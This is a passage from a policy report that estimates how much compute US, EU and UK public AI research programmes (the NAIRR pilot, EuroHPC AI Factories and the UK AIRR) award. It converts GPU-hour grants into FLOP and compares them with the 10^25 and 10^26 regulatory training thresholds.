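Reviewers also check the arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop show a sample request for 18,000 node-hours on TACC's Lonestar6, with four A100s per node. That is 72,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep all 48 A100s that the slides list for Lonestar6 busy for two months. The earlier experiments that the applicants cited as a basis for the request used fewer than 6,000 GPU-hours in total. Michael and Middelkoop criticize the applicants for not showing a calculation that connects those experiments to the final request.

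Another sample proposal, rated excellent, requests 50,000 GPU-hours on Purdue University's Anvil and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi accelerators in San Diego, and breaks the total down by task. The Anvil hours amount to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP on its A100s or 7 × 10^22 on its H100s. But the applicants planned about 200 training runs, and they had measured one at roughly 500 A100 GPU-hours, or 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The thresholds apply to the training of a single model, so the total award greatly overstates how close such a project would come to either threshold.

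A team that wanted 10^25 FLOP would need to justify about 7 million Hopper GPU-hours in the same way. It would also have to show experience at a similar scale, because Michael and Middelkoop list a lack of such experience as a common fault in proposals. Few academic groups have trained a model at that scale.

### CSET's estimate of the early pool

CSET estimated in 2024 how much compute the whole pilot had to distribute. It started from the combined peak speed of the six computing resources then available, 3.77 exaFLOP/s, which it equated with about 5,000 H100s. At the 989 teraFLOP/s per H100 used here, the equivalent would be about 3,800, so CSET probably assumed a slower version of the H100. Summit, an older supercomputer with more than 27,500 GPUs, supplied 87.5% of the 3.77 exaFLOP/s.

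If all of these machines had run at full speed for a year, they would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the American threshold. However, most of their time went to other users. CSET found from the pilot's public project list that AI projects had received about 3.3 million hours. This total mixes GPU-hours and node-hours, so CSET converted each resource's hours to FLOP separately, using its speed per GPU or node.

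At full utilisation, the results add up to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of 10^25 and as much as the six resources together could have performed in ten days. At 40% utilisation, the total falls to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of 10^25.

CSET left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours because the list did not tie them to a particular system. If all of them had been node-hours on Summit, which had six GPUs per node, they would have added about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at full utilisation, bringing the total to 5.1 × 10^24. Even with those hours, the entire early pool was too small to train one model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, let alone the American threshold of 10^26.

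CSET calculated that the combined machines could train GPT-4 in about 64 days at full utilisation, but also that the compute allocated to AI projects was not enough to train it. Both findings can hold because the 64-day figure assumes continuous use of every machine, which no project could get.

### Contributions since 2024

CSET's figure is now out of date. It includes Summit, which was due to close in October 2024 and is not on the 2026 list of resources, and it omits newer machines and commercial providers that have since joined.

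Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that the company, which rents out GPUs, pledged one million H100 GPU-hours in 2025. At the reference conversion, that is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than CSET's whole pool at the same utilisation. It is enough to run about 114 H100s for a year, or to supply twenty projects the size of the Anvil sample. A single team that received all of it would have 14% of 10^25 FLOP and 1.4% of 10^26.

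Some companies contribute cloud credits instead of computing hours. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits to research teams working on drug discovery, new materials and chip design (AIM-AHEAD, *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, 2025). Even if one team received the full amount, it would have to rent Hopper GPUs for 50 cents an hour to reach 10^25 FLOP, far less than cloud providers usually charge. Other awards pay for access to finished models and involve no training.

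The number of GPUs in each federally supported machine limits how much compute a project can get from it. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 Hopper GPUs, of which TACC's Vista has 608, the most of any machine. A project that used all of Vista continuously for twelve months, the normal award period, would get 5.3 million GPU-hours, or 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In January 2026, a project therefore could not have reached 10^25 FLOP within that period on any one of the listed Hopper machines.

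The 1,360 Hopper GPUs could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the roughly 900 A100s on the same list would bring the total to about 2 × 10^25. NAIRR projects get only part of this, because some of the machines also serve other programs, such as ACCESS, NSF's general program for sharing research computers. The current pool could be above or below 10^25 FLOP a year, depending on NAIRR's share, but it is well below 10^26 unless the commercial contributions are much larger than those described here.

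### Typical and largest awards

Dividing CSET's pool of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 35 projects reported in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* gives an estimated average award of about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. This figure is rough because there may have been more than 35 projects by June 2024, when CSET consulted the project list. The average is also a poor guide to the typical award because Summit accepted only projects expected to need at least a fifth of the machine.

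A similar calculation for later years takes three steps:

1. About 900 teams and educators over two and a half years is 360 a year.
2. The federal Hopper and A100 GPUs could supply at most about 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. Voltage Park's contribution brings this to 2.2 × 10^25 if projects used all of it in one year.
3. Dividing by 360 gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP each, or about 43,000 Hopper GPU-hours.

The true average is probably much lower, since step 2 assumes that NAIRR gets all of the federal machines' time. If it gets a quarter of that time, which is a guess, the average falls to about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13,000 GPU-hours. Credits from Microsoft and other companies would raise it somewhat. A few large projects probably also raise the average, while courses lower it. One sample classroom request is for 3,000 hours on half an A100.

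A typical research award is therefore probably around 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European threshold and a ten-thousandth of the American one. If a team used the whole award on one model, it would be close to the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval and monitoring.

*Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of language models built for studying memorisation of training data, documents a much larger award. The project used 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100s that Nvidia provided through its DGX Cloud service, equivalent to running all 64 continuously for a little over four months. At 40% utilisation, the whole project's compute comes to 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model.

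Other DGX Cloud awards may have been larger. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes dedicated access to a cluster of 32 nodes for projects lasting weeks or months. With eight GPUs per node, three months on the full cluster would be about 550,000 GPU-hours. That is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP on A100s or 7.7 × 10^23 on Hopper chips, both less than a tenth of 10^25.

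### Horizon

TACC's new supercomputer, Horizon, could make much larger awards possible. It opened to early users in November 2026, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026). It has 2,000 nodes, each with two GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. Nvidia rates each GPU at about 5,000 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, or about 2,500 teraFLOP/s without it. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about nine and a half months to reach 10^26. The 40% figure may be too high, because the Beam run described earlier reached only 21% on related chips.

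TACC caps requests in its own call for time on Horizon, which is separate from NAIRR. Its *LCCF Allocations* page allows requests of 125,000 to 500,000 node-hours over six months. The maximum equals one million GPU-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of 10^25. TACC expects most requests to be much smaller than the maximum, and it significantly cuts lower-ranked ones. Researchers can also get Horizon time through NAIRR, but one person may lead only one Horizon project across TACC's call and NAIRR. Elsewhere in NAIRR, researchers may lead several projects at once.

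| Award, request or pool | Amount | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated average award | about 13,000 Hopper GPU-hours | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Sample request on Anvil, GPU part | 50,000 GPU-hours | 2.2–7 × 10^22 | 0.2–0.7% |
| *Hubble* | 200,000 A100 GPU-hours | 9 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| Entire pool in 2024, CSET | 3.3 million GPU- and node-hours, less 750,000 unassigned | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |
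| Voltage Park's contribution | 1 million H100 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Ceiling in TACC's own Horizon call | 1 million Blackwell GPU-hours | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% |
| All listed federal Hopper and A100 GPUs for a year, January 2026 | about 20 million GPU-hours | 2 × 10^25 | 200% |

A Deep Partnership on Horizon might provide more compute. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by the grant-writing software company Granted, reports that one such partnership gives selected teams access to "thousands of GB200 GPUs", the type in Horizon. Two thousand of them running for two months would provide about 10^25 FLOP. But the article does not state how long teams get or whether they share the GPUs, and it wrongly presents CSET's 2024 capacity estimate as a current NSF figure. Without confirmation from NSF or TACC, it is weak evidence that any NAIRR award reaches the European threshold.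 The Department of Energy also makes large awards on Frontier and Aurora, through programs separate from NAIRR.

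## European Union: the EuroHPC AI Factory calls

EuroHPC publishes limits on the size of its AI awards, which the NAIRR pilot mostly does not do. The highest documented limit is about 4.6 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. That converts to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Other rules keep a project from using all of those GPU-hours. Research awards are much smaller. The median of seven recent ones is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold.

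The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments and allocates the EU's share of the computing time. Its AI Factories combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical support for AI developers. By January 2026 EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites, but most were still buying or preparing their new machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*. Several sites offer time on older supercomputers in the meantime, so an award in 2026 may run on A100s (Leonardo in Italy, MeluXina in Luxembourg), MI250Xs (LUMI in Finland) or Hopper chips (MareNostrum 5 in Spain, JUPITER in Germany).

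### The access modes

Companies apply through Playground, Fast Lane or Large Scale access, depending on how much computing time they need. Universities, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects apply through AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. Researchers and small AI companies pay nothing, while other industrial users can buy time commercially, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Applicants need not be in the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye among the countries eligible to use machines acquired before 2020.

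The sizes below come from a late-2025 presentation by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*.

| Mode | Size of award | Duration | FLOP on Hopper | FLOP on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 7 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 1.4–7 × 10^22 | 0.45–2.2 × 10^22 |
| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1.1–5 × 10^23 | 0.36–1.6 × 10^23 |
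| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 7 × 10^22 to 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^24 |

The third row switches from GPU-hours to node-hours. MareNostrum 5 has four H100s per node (RNCA's *MareNostrum 5*), and Leonardo has four chips of the A100's generation (University of Innsbruck's *LEONARDO Supercomputer*). LUMI and JUPITER also have four GPUs per node. The maximum of 90,000 node-hours is therefore 360,000 GPU-hours, seven times the Fast Lane maximum. On LUMI, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

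Small awards are quick to get. EuroHPC handles Playground applications in the order they arrive, without a competition, and gives access within two working days (EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025)). Over three months, 5,000 GPU-hours would keep two or three GPUs running. Fast Lane applicants wait four working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits them to one supercomputer, as in Playground. The Fast Lane maximum would keep about 23 GPUs running for three months.

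The two larger modes involve more review. Large Scale has two deadlines a month, and an industry panel assesses proposals for innovation and impact. Scientific and technical reviewers assess AI for Science proposals and also consider the quality of the work plan. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists six AI for Science deadlines for the year and says a decision will follow within a month of each.

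On Hopper chips, a Playground award falls just short of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a training run, while a full Fast Lane award exceeds it. A company that put 2.4 million Hopper GPU-hours into one model would exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty would prohibit training, but would reach only about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### The ceiling on MareNostrum 5

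EuroHPC sets the minimum and maximum request separately for each machine, and at least one maximum is higher than 2.4 million GPU-hours. The Large Scale call, reproduced in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, uses MareNostrum 5 as an example and gives 4,644,864 GPU-hours. The call describes this figure as the "maximum resources available per proposal", so it limits a single award and is not the pool that all projects share.

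The figure seems to be a fixed share of the machine's GPU time. *MareNostrum 5* (Vicente, 2025) shows a GPU partition of seven groups with 160 nodes each. With four H100s per node, that makes 4,480 GPUs. Twelve per cent of their time over 360 days is exactly 4,644,864 GPU-hours.

The whole amount would provide 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but a project could not use it all. The call sets a monthly maximum of 339,000 GPU-hours on this partition. Applicants are told to divide their request by this maximum to find the shortest possible duration, which is 13.7 months for a request at the ceiling. The call's example gives 12 months, perhaps because EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limit Large Scale projects to one year. At the maximum rate, a project could use about 4.07 million GPU-hours in 12 months, or 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to running about 460 H100s all year.

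Even this may be optimistic, because the call describes the 339,000 GPU-hours as the amount available on the partition each month, which may mean the total for all Large Scale projects. In that case, EuroHPC could grant a request at the ceiling only by giving no other company time on MareNostrum 5 for a year.

JUPITER is a much larger machine, so the rule for setting its ceiling matters more. There is no evidence that EuroHPC applies MareNostrum's limit of 12 per cent of GPU time to JUPITER. If it did, the ceiling over 360 days would be about 25 million GPU-hours, or 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. The Czech presentation, which covers JUPITER, gives 2.4 million GPU-hours as the top of the Large Scale range. This suggests a lower ceiling, but only weakly, because the same presentation's figure is too low for MareNostrum 5.

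### Quotas and closed machines

EuroHPC controls part of each supercomputer's time, and the countries that helped pay for the machine control the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits industrial users to 30% of EuroHPC's part and AI for Science to 25%. Most of the remainder is for Regular and Extreme Scale Access. These are the modes for traditional supercomputing, and they allow larger awards than AI for Science.

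The MareNostrum ceiling looks high compared with these percentages. The EU paid 47% of the acquisition cost of the EuroHPC machines that preceded JUPITER (€240 million of €510 million). If EuroHPC has about the same share of MareNostrum 5's time, and the industrial quota applies evenly to every machine, all companies together could use about 14% of the GPU partition. One project at the ceiling would use 12%.

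Some applicants also have priority. Startups that have won an award from the EU's European Innovation Council accelerator skip the evaluation for industrial access, and EU-funded research projects skip it for AI for Science. Other applicants compete for the remaining time, and some machines have had none left. According to the copy of the Large Scale call, MareNostrum 5 and LUMI's GPU partition are closed to new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand", so companies could not get time on the machine with the highest documented ceiling.

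The academic track has had the same problem. In May 2026 Leonardo and MeluXina were closed to new AI for Science projects, according to Granted's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. EuroHPC was still accepting proposals in early December for a deadline on the 11th, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) warns that some partitions may be unavailable and advises applicants to choose another. Switching can reduce the compute an award provides, since a GPU-hour on Leonardo yields about a third as many FLOP as one on MareNostrum 5.

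Figures for a whole round are available for 2024, when the predecessor of AI for Science made awards of fixed sizes. Chris Stylianou of EuroCC Cyprus, the Cypriot centre that helps EuroHPC applicants, listed the computing time available at each deadline. The three largest machines accounted for 96% of it.

| Machine | Pool per deadline, node-hours | Fixed award, node-hours | FLOP per award |
|---|---|---|---|
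| Leonardo | 545,865 | 50,000 | 9 × 10^22 |
| LUMI | 351,455 | 35,000 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 129,377 | 32,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The round had room for about 24 projects on these machines. The projects' combined time comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the 10^25 threshold. MareNostrum 5 supplied an eighth of the node-hours but almost 30% of the FLOP, because its chips are newer.

### What projects have received

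EuroHPC publishes a page for each supported project, listing the machine, the dates and the amount of computing time. Seven awards from late 2025 and 2026 match AI for Science awards in size and approximate length. The largest went to *Foundation models for unstructured physics simulations*, *EuroDistil-Compact* and *EWM*, which studies models that learn from video and other data to predict how a scene will develop. *EuroLoop* and *WeatherGenerator Applications* received slightly less. *Slovene Sovereign AI*, which adapts an existing language model to Slovene, and *AIM-Micro*, which studies the structure of metals, received less than half the maximum.

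| Project | Machine | Node-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulations | JUPITER | 90,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| EuroDistil-Compact | JUPITER | 90,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| EWM | Leonardo | 90,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6% |
| WeatherGenerator | Leonardo | 85,244 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% |
| EuroLoop | Leonardo | 85,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% |
| Slovene Sovereign AI | Leonardo | 40,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% |
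| AIM-Micro | MareNostrum 5 | 34,000 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9% |

The median of the seven awards is 85,244 node-hours. The median in FLOP, 1.6 × 10^23, is more useful because the machines differ so much. AIM-Micro, for example, has the fewest node-hours but ranks third in FLOP. An eighth award, 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina, would barely change either median. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, by winning team member vantuan5644, values this award at about $300,000 at commercial prices.

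The seven projects are a small and probably non-random sample. EuroHPC had supported 2,334 projects by January 2026, averaging about 62,000 node-hours each, but that average covers every access mode and includes machines without GPUs. Still, five of the seven awards are within 6% of the maximum, which suggests that the maximum limits what teams request and that many would use more if it were higher.

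Older awards were similar in FLOP. *Generation of instruction datasets for Iberian languages* and *CHEMULATION*, which trains models to imitate atmospheric chemistry, each received 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 in 2025. Each award matches the fixed size from 2024 and converts to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The big change since then is JUPITER, where an award of 90,000 node-hours provides three times as many FLOP as the same award on Leonardo.

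For most of these projects, the relevant threshold is the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Six of the seven awards exceed it in total, but few projects use a whole award to train one model. The Slovene team plans to continue training Google's Gemma 3 on more than 100 billion tokens. For the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens would take 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the award and about half of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the Commission would treat the team as the provider of a new model if Gemma 3's training compute were unknown.

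EuroLoop could come closer to using its full award on a single model. It plans language models of up to 7 billion parameters that pass each token through the same layers several times. The formula used above for Gemma assumes one pass, so it underestimates the compute needed to train such a model. 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3.6 trillion tokens with one pass per token, or roughly 900 billion tokens with four.

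The published data on industrial awards uses inconsistent units. For example, the heading for *Abkarino*, a language model for chemists, lists 610,000 node-hours on Leonardo over twelve months, but the project description lists a request for 610,000 GPU-hours. The description is more likely to be right, since 610,000 node-hours would be 2.44 million GPU-hours, slightly above the top of the Large Scale range. At 610,000 GPU-hours, the award provides 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

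The Italian company Ingegneria Informatica is listed with an award of 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo for two months from October 2025, under the title *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*. That figure, too, is probably in GPU-hours. The project probably produced EngGPT2, judging by its leader, Salvatore Cipolla, and its plan for a medium-sized mixture-of-experts model. EngGPT2 took about 250,000 A100 GPU-hours on up to 512 GPUs. An award of 300,000 node-hours would be 1.2 million GPU-hours, but 512 GPUs running for two months use only 750,000. If the unit is GPU-hours, the award comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

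Ingegneria Informatica had wanted to move to MareNostrum 5 for its H100s, but the listed award is on Leonardo. Both companies' awards are well below the Large Scale ceiling and about the same size in FLOP as the academic ones.

### How long JUPITER would take

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest machine in the AI Factory network. Slides from RIKEN R-CCS's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) describe a GPU partition, called the Booster, of about 6,000 nodes with four GH200 chips each. That makes about 24,000 GPUs. At the reference conversion, the whole partition performs

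24,000 × 1.4 × 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per hour.

The machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^26 in about four months, and it would perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a full year. These figures assume that all 24,000 GPUs work on one model at 40% utilisation without interruption. At 20% utilisation, which some recent runs on far fewer chips have barely exceeded, the machine would need 25 days for 10^25 FLOP and eight months for 10^26.

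The largest of the JUPITER awards above, 90,000 node-hours, equals 15 hours of the whole partition, or 0.17% of its annual capacity. A team would need about 20 such awards to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 200 to reach 10^26. A Large Scale award of 2.4 million GPU-hours would equal 100 hours of the partition, or 1.1% of its annual capacity.

The hardware could therefore cross both thresholds, but EuroHPC controls only part of its time and divides that among many users. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER Launching Europe's Exascale Era* (2025) explains that EuroHPC and its German partners jointly allocate the machine's time. The EU paid half the acquisition cost of its exascale machines, including JUPITER. If EuroHPC has half of JUPITER's time, the 30% industrial quota amounts to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year and the 25% AI for Science quota to 3.7 × 10^25.

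Either quota could supply several training runs of 10^25 FLOP if EuroHPC gave it to only a few teams. But the two quotas combined, 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would not quite be enough for one run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Future AI Factories may have larger or faster machines, since EuroHPC expects the biggest to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors. In a draft amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation, the Council of the EU (2025) describes supercomputers of that size as capable of developing only "middle-range AI models". That description is reasonable when compared with the largest known training runs. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy all of JUPITER for about 20 months. Under the AI Act, however, a model trained on all of JUPITER for two weeks would already count as posing systemic risk.

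## United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource

The largest award offered in any AI Research Resource (AIRR) call so far is 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. That is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and a fiftieth of the American threshold of 10^26. That call closed in July 2026. The two routes still open in December 2026 offer 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, and most AIRR projects have probably received awards of about that size.

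The AIRR has two machines that share an application system. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which counts as one GPU. The University of Cambridge runs the other, which was Dawn until October 2026 and is now Zenith. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, manages the calls below with a government department. Successful applicants pay nothing for the computing time but get no money for staff or other costs.

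| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | FLOP on Isambard-AI | Maximum as a share of 10^25 | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.14% | Open |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.28% | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 0.7–2.1 × 10^23 | 2% | Closed January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | 2.8 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 | 14% | Closed December 2025 |
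| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 | 20% | Closed July 2026 |

### The two open routes

Gateway is for researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations, including first-time users of AI supercomputers. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff give each application a light review and allocate computing time every two weeks. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized businesses developing AI products, and UKRI aims to get them onto a machine within two weeks.

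On both routes, a team that has used more than 90% of its award can ask once for another 50%. This raises the maximums to 15,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours, or 2.1 × 10^22 and 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP on Isambard-AI.

Applicants can choose Zenith instead, where a GPU-hour provides about two and a half times as many FLOP. A Gateway award there provides 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP and a Rapid Access award 7.2 × 10^22. With the extra 50%, Rapid Access reaches 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A small company would reach that threshold only if it achieved 40% utilisation and spent the whole award on one training run, which is unlikely for a team new to the machine.

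Dawn provided less compute per GPU-hour. A Gateway award there came to between 6.6 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, depending on the peak speed assumed for Dawn's Intel chips. When UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in October 2026, the compute in a Cambridge award at least tripled, although the number of GPU-hours stayed the same.

### How the ceiling rose

Gateway and Rapid Access were the only regular routes when the AIRR opened in July 2025, so regular awards were limited to 20,000 GPU-hours. The launch guidance, the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, promised that routes for larger projects would follow. A pilot call had just invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects on Isambard-AI, but its notice, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gave no maximum award.

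The UK government opened the Innovator route on 7 November 2025, offering up to 150,000 GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. AI for Science followed two weeks later with a ceiling of 1 million GPU-hours. It covered fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research, and the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) presented it as the first call in a series. AI Open Access followed in June 2026 with a ceiling of 1.4 million GPU-hours. It covered the same scientific fields and took over some of Innovator's subjects.

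The ceiling therefore rose seventyfold in eleven months, from 2.8 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The biggest increase was fiftyfold, from 20,000 to 1 million GPU-hours in November 2025. The last was 40%, to 1.4 million GPU-hours, and partly reflects a longer deadline. A project can keep about 230 GPUs running for six months with 1 million GPU-hours. With 1.4 million, it can run 320 GPUs for six months, but only 160 over the full year that Open Access allows.

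Both of the highest ceilings exceed 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a training run. The 10^25 threshold is still far away, and the pools show why the UK could not raise the ceiling to that level without changing what the calls are for. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* gives AI for Science an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours across Isambard-AI and Dawn. The UK government's *AI open access call* gives up to 8 million on Isambard-AI alone, which is

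8,000,000 × 1.4 × 10^18 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The entire call provides slightly more compute than one training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A project at the ceiling gets 17.5% of this compute, so a team would need the equivalent of five such awards to reach that threshold, leaving 1 million GPU-hours for everyone else. The Innovator pool was smaller, at 2 million GPU-hours or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 13 projects at its ceiling.

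### How the larger calls divide their pools

Two expert panellists reviewed each AI for Science application. For Innovator and Open Access, UKRI used distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant scores about five, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to submit their reviews on time. UKRI divides applications into separate pools so that nobody scores a direct competitor.

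After the reviews, applications go into three tiers. Top-tier applications get computing time first. If their requests exceed the time available, UKRI chooses among them partly at random. Any remaining time goes to middle-tier applications, again with some random selection, until it runs out. Bottom-tier applications get nothing. Six top-tier requests for 1.4 million GPU-hours each would total 8.4 million, so the Open Access pool could not support them all in full.

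Open Access also gives each review pool its own share of the budget. With two equal pools, for example, each would have 4 million GPU-hours, and a single project at the ceiling would take more than a third of its pool. A university may submit any number of applications but cannot know in advance which will succeed, so the AIRR is a poor basis for planning one very large training run.

UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. For teams that had not, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until they had shown that their plans were feasible and would work at a larger scale. Its example of sufficient evidence was using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which takes about 14 GPUs running for the whole month. A team that passed would have five months to use the remaining 140,000 hours of a maximum award, which would take about 38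 GPUs. The rule therefore does little to hold back a capable team, but it stops an inexperienced one from tying up 150,000 hours that it cannot use.

Open Access projects have usage quotas that spread their computing over the life of the award. The UK government does not give their size in its guidance. If the quotas require roughly even use, a project with the maximum award could not use 1,000 GPUs for two months, even though the award would cover about that much computing. It would have to train more slowly on a few hundred GPUs. UKRI and the department can also pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

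Businesses face a further limit because free computing time counts as a subsidy. In a small company's industrial research project, compute from the AIRR may make up at most 70% of the total eligible costs. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45%. If the government valued a GPU-hour at £2, an illustrative figure, an award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would be worth £2.8 million, and the company would have to find another £1.2 million for industrial research or £3.4 million for experimental development. Academic projects are exempt from this requirement.

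### The Sovereign AI offer to startups

Since spring 2026, startups have also been able to get AIRR time through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies and gives some of them compute. Its *Procurement* page set a maximum of 1 million GPU-hours per startup, the same as for AI for Science awards and equal to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Isambard-AI. The initial round has since closed, and the fund's description of the offer no longer gives a maximum.

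Applicants had to do substantial AI research and development in the UK. The fund judged them on their relevance to national capability, their growth prospects, the quality and ambition of their research, and whether they really needed a lot of compute. It also carries out due diligence and expects recipients to comply with the law, including UK copyright law. UKRI would not consider a startup for both Sovereign AI and Open Access, even if it qualified for both.

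The first six recipients were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, according to the UK government's April 2026 press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. In return for the compute, several of them gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investment. If all six had received the maximum award, the total would have been 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one training run at the EU threshold.

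At least one recipient, Cosine, got half the maximum. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company, which makes coding models for defence and other regulated industries, received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. That is 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of 10^25. If Cosine used it all on a single run, it could train a standard model with 30 billion parameters on nearly 4 trillion tokens. Such a model would be substantial for a company that had raised $8 million, but small compared with the leading models.

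Some of these hours will not go to training. Doubleword uses Isambard-AI for inference (running finished models), according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Inference for customers does not count towards a training threshold, so the FLOP equivalent of Doubleword's award would be a poor guide to the size of any model it trains.

Applicants have requested far more compute than the fund first awarded. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours. The average request was about 330,000 GPU-hours, or 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, the requests total about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the American threshold for a single model and would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. In June 2026 the fund doubled the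 compute available to startups, but it did not announce the number of hours.

### What projects have received

Cosine's award is one of the few in the UK with a published size. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes an academic project of similar scale, UK-LLM, which builds language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish as well as English. Its team at University College London has used more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to study how far such models generalise from their training data and how far they memorise it. That is at least 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but such a study needs many training runs, so the largest single model must have taken less. The total is more than three times the Innovator ceiling, so the team must have had a larger award or combined several.

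Most projects have been much smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) put the number of projects at more than 350 by January 2026. No Innovator projects had started by then, because the UK government set 16 February as their earliest start date, and AI for Science had only just stopped taking applications. Nearly all of the 350 must therefore have come through Gateway, Rapid Access or the trial periods before them.

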